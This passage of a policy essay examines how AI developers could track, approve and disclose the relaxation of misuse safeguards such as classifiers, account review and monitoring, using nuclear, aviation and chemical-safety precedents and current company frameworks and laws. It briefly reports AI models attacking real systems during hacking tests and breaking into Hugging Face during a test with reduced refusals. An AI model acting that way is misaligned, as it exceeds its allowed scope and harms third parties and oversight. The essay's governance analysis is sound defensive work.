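Switching off the refrigeration also undermined another safeguard, the tank's temperature alarm. The liquid was now always warmer than the temperature at which the alarm was meant to sound, so the alarm could no longer give a useful warning that a reaction had started.

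Putting everything back into service might not have prevented the disaster, since the scrubber and the flare tower were designed for much smaller releases. Refrigeration would probably have slowed the reaction and given the operators more time, though nobody can say how much. Accounts differ on whether the scrubber worked properly when the operators tried to use it.

The biggest dispute is over how the water got in. According to one account, workers washing out pipes that evening hadn't inserted a metal disc to seal off the section they were cleaning, and water leaked through valves into the tank. Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker deliberately connected a hose to the tank. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant working for the company, argued in 1988 that the washing water had too little pressure to reach the tank, and that a pipe it would have passed through was dry. Union Carbide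 has not publicly named the worker, and some former employees of the plant reject its account.

Sabotage would explain the water in the tank but not the condition of the safeguards, which were meant to handle a reaction whatever its cause. The refrigeration, scrubber and flare tower had gone out of use at different times, for different, ordinary reasons. A rule like a nuclear plant's limiting conditions could have required the company to restore the refrigeration within days or empty the tank, and could have prohibited storing the chemical while both the refrigeration and the flare tower were out of use.

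### A register for AI safeguards

AI developers could copy much of this without calculating any risks. Aviation's three-, ten- and 120-day repair intervals are standard categories, and airlines don't work out a new probability each time something breaks. A developer could likewise keep a register of every open relaxation, with an expiry date and any compensating measure. The chatbot company's register might look like this:

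| Open relaxation | Expires | Compensating measure | Safeguards affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher message limit for paying customers | 30 June | None | Account review, which needs time to act |
| Reviewers take four days instead of two | 14 June | Same-day review of the most serious flags | Account review |
| Daily retraining paused | 7 June | Engineers add urgent jailbreaks by hand | Model refusals; classifier |

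The last column shows that two of the relaxations affect account review, so someone should test them together. The company can fill in that column from its dependency map.

Expiry dates work well in aviation because an aircraft with an overdue repair can't legally take off. Software can be just as strict if the safeguard comes back on automatically unless someone renews the relaxation. This could have shortened the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers for contractors. A register alone wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic didn't know about the gap. But if the flag that caused it had expired automatically, either the classifiers would have come back on or someone would have had to ask why the contractors' platforms needed the flag.

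Permission to remove a safeguard temporarily may need to expire on something other than a date. AISI kept allowing open internet access in its tests as models became more capable, so its permission should perhaps have expired with each new model. In aviation, the FAA already allows some repair intervals to be counted in flights instead of days.

No leading AI developer appears to publish such a register, though some may keep one internally. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, requires organisations to list the controls they use and justify omitting any of the standard's own. That list covers planned omissions but doesn't track temporary ones. US federal agencies keep a closer equivalent for ordinary computer security. Their "plans of action and milestones" list known weaknesses and the dates by which the agency expects to fix them. However, a system often keeps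 running after a fix is overdue, so these dates are less binding than aviation's.

Numerical risk budgets are much harder to copy. On paper, the chatbot company could calculate one. It expects 0.4 successes a year with the classifier and about 90 without it, and its limit is one. It could therefore switch the classifier off for a total of

(1 − 0.4) / (90 − 0.4) × 365 ≈ 2.4 days a year

The 90 is a guess, but an error in it would hardly matter here, because the allowance would still be 2.2 days if the reviewers missed every campaign. A developer can sometimes assume the worst case instead of measuring a failure rate.

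The other inputs, how many campaigns the company faces and how many get past the model's refusals, are harder to replace. Nuclear engineers can use decades of records on pumps and valves, but AI developers mostly lack comparable failure rates, and they change their models so often that old figures soon become unreliable. Unlike pumps and valves, attackers can also respond to an outage. If news of a one-day outage attracted 50 campaigns, the company would expect four or five successes that day, several times its limit for the whole year.

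Until developers have better figures, they could cap the number of relaxations open at once, forbid two that affect the same safeguard unless someone has tested them together, and refuse extensions when there is no compensating measure. These simpler rules would sometimes block a harmless change or allow a harmful one. But they would have stopped the chatbot company from raising its message limit and slowing down account review at the same time, without anyone having to estimate a probability.

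## Who must approve a removal, and when the case must be reopened

A register of relaxations works only if somebody has to fill it in. Whether an AI company must do that, or get anyone's permission, depends on its own safety framework and a few new laws. These rules were written mostly for new models, and are harder to apply when a model stays the same but a safeguard around it is removed. If the chatbot company deletes its output classifier and changes nothing else, expected successes rise from 0.4 a year to about 90. Must anyone reassess the risk, approve the deletion or disclose it?

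### The companies' own frameworks

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from February 2026, Anthropic promises to keep at least a fixed set of protections on models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* lists classifiers, access controls and security controls among these protections. Deleting the classifier from such a model would break the promise. It is less clear whether raising the score at which the classifier blocks an answer would also break it, because the classifier would still be there. Version 3.0 also drops the previous version's references to cyber operations, so it sets no similar minimum for the classifiers that block hacking.

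Anthropic's approval rules apply to its periodic Risk Reports rather than to individual safeguards. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers' models already pose. An outside reviewer must examine the report only if it covers a "highly capable" model (a very high threshold) and Anthropic has redacted it significantly. A third party also checks once a year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

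OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closer to answering the question. It covers "any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model" that makes the current Safeguards Report "no longer reasonably applicable". A Safeguards Report matches each route to severe harm with the safeguards against it, so removing one of those safeguards should count as such a change. But the framework's examples are fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights and adding significant features, so an engineer who wanted to loosen a filter could reasonably conclude that the rule didn't apply. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders, settles doubtful cases only if someone brings them to it.

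The group then makes a recommendation, and the CEO or someone the CEO chooses decides. Leadership can also decide without the group. A board committee can review the decision afterwards, and the board can reverse it.

Two other passages in OpenAI's framework bear on removals. One requires formal change management, in which OpenAI authorises, documents, tests and approves each change to "systems, applications, and infrastructure" and keeps a way to undo it. Removing a safeguard needs almost exactly this process, but the requirement appears among the controls for protecting models and company systems from attackers, and the framework doesn't explicitly extend it to misuse classifiers. The other passage allows OpenAI to require weaker safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that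 it doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI must therefore disclose when it weakens safeguards to keep up with a competitor, but might not have to disclose when it does so because users complained about delays.

OpenAI is revising this framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises to bring the company's safeguards together "across training and deployment", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* describes the work as a rewrite. The wider scope would matter for exemptions because the current text is mainly about deployments, while the models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, with what OpenAI called "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it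 monitors, so somebody will eventually propose reducing the monitoring. A good test of the revised framework will be whether that proposal triggers a review.

Google DeepMind builds its process around a safety case. Under its *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), an internal governance body must approve the case before general release, and the company keeps reviewing and updating both the safeguards and the case afterwards. In the 2026 version, that body also reviews material updates. This comes closest to the principle that the case should always match the system. But although the case must be approved before release, it can be updated after the change that made the update necessary.

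### The European code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. The report must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The chatbot company could use its dependency map to write conditions such as "the output classifier misses more than 2% of campaigns" or "account reviewers no longer receive the classifier's flags". Deleting the classifier would then meet a stated condition, and the code lists meeting such a condition as one of the grounds for reopening the report.

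Without such a list, the duty to update applies when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification has been "materially undermined". If the reason for the update is a deliberate change to a model, the company must finish a full reassessment before making the changed model available.

Deleting a classifier probably counts as a change to the model, because the European Commission's glossary treats versions "with different safety and/or security mitigations" as versions of the same model. A company could argue instead that the filter is separate software and that the code covers models, not the systems built around them.

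Even on that reading, the AI Office doesn't have to approve anything. The company confirms its own update and gives the office access to it within five business days, or somewhat later if it sends an interim report first. The code encourages some separation inside the company. One accepted arrangement is to have an executive who monitors risk and isn't responsible for research or products. A product manager who wants faster replies shouldn't approve deleting the classifier.

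The code has a backstop, but it can fail in this case. Companies must update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do and what it has access to) are unchanged. Loosening a filter might not change any of these, so it might not lead to an update. Removing a human reviewer might count as a change, since the code lists the level of human oversight among affordances and other sources of risk.

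A less prominent requirement would cover more relaxations of safeguards. Companies must keep a detailed, up-to-date description of their safety mitigations, so every relaxation should be recorded there. They have to show the description to the AI Office only on request, however, so the office has to know to ask for it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for meeting European and Californian requirements, uses the same "materially undermined" test. Its examples are further training, new integrations that increase risk, and serious incidents, but they don't include a weaker safeguard. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has better wording. It calls for a full reassessment after material changes to the model's "configurations", which plainly include a filter's threshold, or to the assumptions behind the decision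 to accept the risk. METR, which evaluates frontier models, says the template isn't its recommendation to developers.

Even with better wording, a company would still have to decide which changes are "material". If it judges each change separately, it could dismiss all ten of the 20% increases in the previous section as immaterial, although together they raise the risk sixfold. It should compare the changed system with the one that the last full assessment covered, not with last week's version.

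### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each developer explains in its published framework how it decides which modifications are substantial. Removing a filter that runs outside the model probably doesn't modify the model, so it may not trigger a report.

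The law can still apply indirectly, because developers must follow the frameworks they publish and may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. If the chatbot company were covered and had promised an output classifier in its framework, deleting the classifier would break the law. Deleting it might not break the law if the company had promised only "appropriate safeguards", which gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises.

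SB 53 is stricter about changes to the framework itself. A developer must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both keep compliance documents separate from their better-known safety frameworks. OpenAI has designated its governance framework as the one the law requires, even though OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. Rewriting a better-known framework therefore doesn't necessarily trigger the 30-day requirement. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to largely follow California's law, so the same would probably be true there.

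| Rule | Must the company reassess? | Who approves? | Must it disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's RSP 3.0 | In periodic Risk Reports; minimum protections apply to some models | The company | In the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Yes, if the Safeguards Report no longer applies | The CEO or a delegate | Clearly so only if it is responding to a competitor |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Yes, through updates to the safety case | An internal body, for material updates | No clear duty |
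| EU code | Yes, if the change materially undermines the justification | The company | To the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | If the company's own framework requires it | The company | If the change substantially modifies the model |

Most of these rules probably require some reassessment for a deletion as drastic as the chatbot's. None requires the company to get outside permission, and the company largely decides whether a rule applies to smaller relaxations.

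### What a report every few months can catch

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the new RSP. Anthropic expects to publish one every three to six months, covering all its models, including those it uses only internally. For each of four kinds of catastrophic risk, the report has a section on changes to mitigations since the previous report. No other leading developer publishes anything closer to a record of removals, and outsiders can check the report against later events.

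A periodic report can't stop a company from relaxing a safeguard in a day. If the chatbot company published such a report every six months and deleted the classifier at a random moment, the deletion would stay undisclosed for three months on average. About 22 misuse campaigns would succeed in that time. If the company deleted the classifier the day after a report came out, about 45 would succeed before the next one.

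Temporary removals are even easier to miss. If the company prepares its list by comparing the safeguards in place on two report dates, a two-week suspension would show up only if a report date fell within it. With reports six months apart, the chance of that is about 8%. To catch these removals, the company would need to compile the list from a log of every change.

A list of changes also contains only the changes the company knows about. In February, Anthropic named "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" as one of its protections. By then, contractors it had not manually vetted had been using its models without the classifiers for about nine months.

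The same report rated the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's own models as "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic raised its rating for risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during hacking tests. Raising the rating was honest, and the public might not otherwise have learned that Anthropic's view had changed. But one of those incidents had happened in January, and nobody had noticed it when the "very low" rating came out in February. That rating was therefore based on incomplete evidence, and more frequent reports would have had the same problem until somebody searched the transcripts.

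### Sorting changes before making them

US nuclear plants report many of their changes even less often than Anthropic does, at intervals of up to two years. Such infrequent reporting can work because a regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, requires the operator to sort each change before making it. The regulation covers changes to the plant or its procedures as the safety analysis report describes them, and tests or experiments that the report doesn't describe.

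The operator may go ahead without the NRC's approval only if the change leaves the licence's technical specifications alone and meets none of eight criteria. Broadly, the operator needs approval first if the change would

- cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of an accident the report covers, or in the likelihood or consequences of an equipment malfunction (four criteria),
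- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new kind of result (two criteria),
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material,
- depart from the method of evaluation that the safety analysis used.

If a change that needs a full evaluation meets none of these criteria, the operator must still write down why, keep the record and send the NRC a summary. An inspector can then check the reasoning, even though nobody outside the plant approved the change.

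Deleting the chatbot's classifier would fail the first criterion. Swapping it for the faster one, which doubles successes from 0.4 to 0.8 a year, would probably need approval too, even though that is within the company's limit of one. The criteria measure how far a change moves the plant from its approved state, so an operator can't use up its whole safety margin without asking. The last criterion would stop the company from justifying a weaker classifier by switching to an easier test. The rule also covers tests, so a team that wanted to switch off safeguards for a hacking evaluation would have to go through the same sorting, unless the safety case already described that evaluation.

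The weakness of this rule is that the operator decides which changes need prior approval. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant around 2010, largely under this rule. In January 2012 a tube in one of the new generators leaked. Inspectors found unexpected wear in many others, and the company permanently closed the plant in 2013. Critics argued that the new design differed enough from the old one to need the NRC's approval beforehand. An AI developer would also be tempted to describe a change as minor, and there would probably be less data to show otherwise.

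American chemical plants work under a rule that doesn't involve prior approval by a regulator at all. The process safety standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, dates from 1992 and requires a written procedure for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and operating procedures. Before any such change, the plant must address

- its technical basis,
- its effect on safety and health,
- any changes needed in operating procedures,
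- how long it will last,
- who has to authorise it.

The plant must also inform and train the affected workers before restarting the process. At the chatbot company, this would mean telling the account reviewers that they were about to lose their flags. The reviewers might well be the first to point out that they couldn't do their job without the flags.

This rule did not apply at Bhopal. Under it, someone would have had to write down why the refrigeration was being turned off, for how long and on whose authority. The managers could still have approved the shutdown, but they would have found it harder to let it continue for six months.

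The chemical rule exempts a "replacement in kind", a new part that meets the same design specification as the old one. This exemption is sensible for pumps, but it works for an AI safeguard only if the safeguard has a specification, such as a maximum miss rate on a fixed set of attacks at a stated threshold. Otherwise a team could call any new classifier a replacement in kind. If nightly retraining produced a classifier that met the specification, it could qualify for the exemption and need no paperwork.

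An AI company could adopt the chemical rule now, since the rule needs no regulator. The nuclear rule is harder to copy in full because no authority currently licenses safeguards on frontier models, so a company has nowhere to send serious changes. But it could still sort changes as the nuclear rule does. Engineers would make minor changes alone and record their reasons, and any change that met one of the criteria would go to a board committee or an outside evaluator before it took effect. Developers change their systems so often that sending every change to a committee would be unworkable, and people would soon find ways to avoid it.

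### Can companies supervise themselves?

Critics of the current arrangement mainly object that companies approve their own relaxations and can rewrite the rules when these become inconvenient. They cite Anthropic's February revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), version 3.0. Earlier versions implied that the company would pause development or deployment if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language and changed a demanding security standard, meant to stop state-backed thieves, from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

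Williams and Freund, who research AI policy at GovAI, point out that Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had, and that the old promise was weaker than many people believed. Its first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". A footnote in the second widened this to cases where a competitor was about to reach a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic didn't correct the impression that the promise was binding, and some people now trust its other promises less.

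Defenders reply that fixed rules become outdated and can backfire. Under the old RSP, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger very expensive measures or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. OpenAI's framework shows how quickly such rules can become outdated. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the "Critical" level of capability, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model at that level for cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, two weeks after the company announced that it would revise the framework.

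But a dated rule can still help. The 2025 text requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When early evidence suggested that Astra might have reached that level, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It cited both that evidence and the Hugging Face incident, so the rule doesn't fully account for these decisions.

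A framework has to change as models do, as the defenders say, but that doesn't mean the company should be the only judge of each change. Nuclear plants alter their equipment all the time under flexible rules, but someone else decides the serious cases. Rewriting a promise about future models also differs from weakening a safeguard that people rely on today. Even if nobody can foresee what a 2028 model will need, that has little bearing on whether to delete a working classifier this week.

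Defenders offer disclosure as a check instead, and Williams and Freund, after some initial doubts, concluded that it partly makes up for the lost commitment. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic answered that no well-established organisations existed to do broader outside reviews. That answer is weaker now than it was in February, because OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would independently evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The pilot includes a secure place to work on site, and protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Embedded evaluators could notice a relaxed safeguard within days if their remit lets them inspect the configuration in use.

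Williams and Freund also suggest an easy improvement, requiring the board's approval before Anthropic deploys models above a certain level of capability. It could require the same approval before removing any safeguard that the last Risk Report relied on. Directors are not closely involved in the engineering, so they would depend on what staff told them, but the team proposing a removal would at least have to write an explanation.

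### When approval becomes paperwork

Requiring more signatures doesn't guarantee closer scrutiny. Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod crash, which killed 14 people over Afghanistan in 2006, found that the safety case had become essentially a paperwork exercise. The people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, a mistake that masking encourages.

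BAE Systems, which prepared most of the case, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The Ministry of Defence's project team accepted the work anyway. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, supported it without having read BAE's reports, so having an outside approver made no difference. Haddon-Cave recommended much shorter safety cases, written in-house and easy to understand, which would give reviewers less reason to skip reading them.

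AI companies risk a related failure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the 2026 critique from safety assurance researchers, found that work on alignment safety cases is biased towards release decisions, and most of the rules above share that bias. Releasing a new model triggers tests, reports and approvals, while weakening the safeguards on an old one triggers them only if somebody decides that the change is significant. A company could produce an excellent safety case for a release, obtain every required signature, and still let the case become a Nimrod-style document within months.

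A company can use the method Anthropic used on permission prompts to test whether its approvers are really checking removal requests. It could occasionally submit a request with a planted flaw, such as test results from a configuration that no longer exists, and withdraw it before anyone removes the safeguard. If the approvers approve the flawed request, the approval step is not working as a safeguard.
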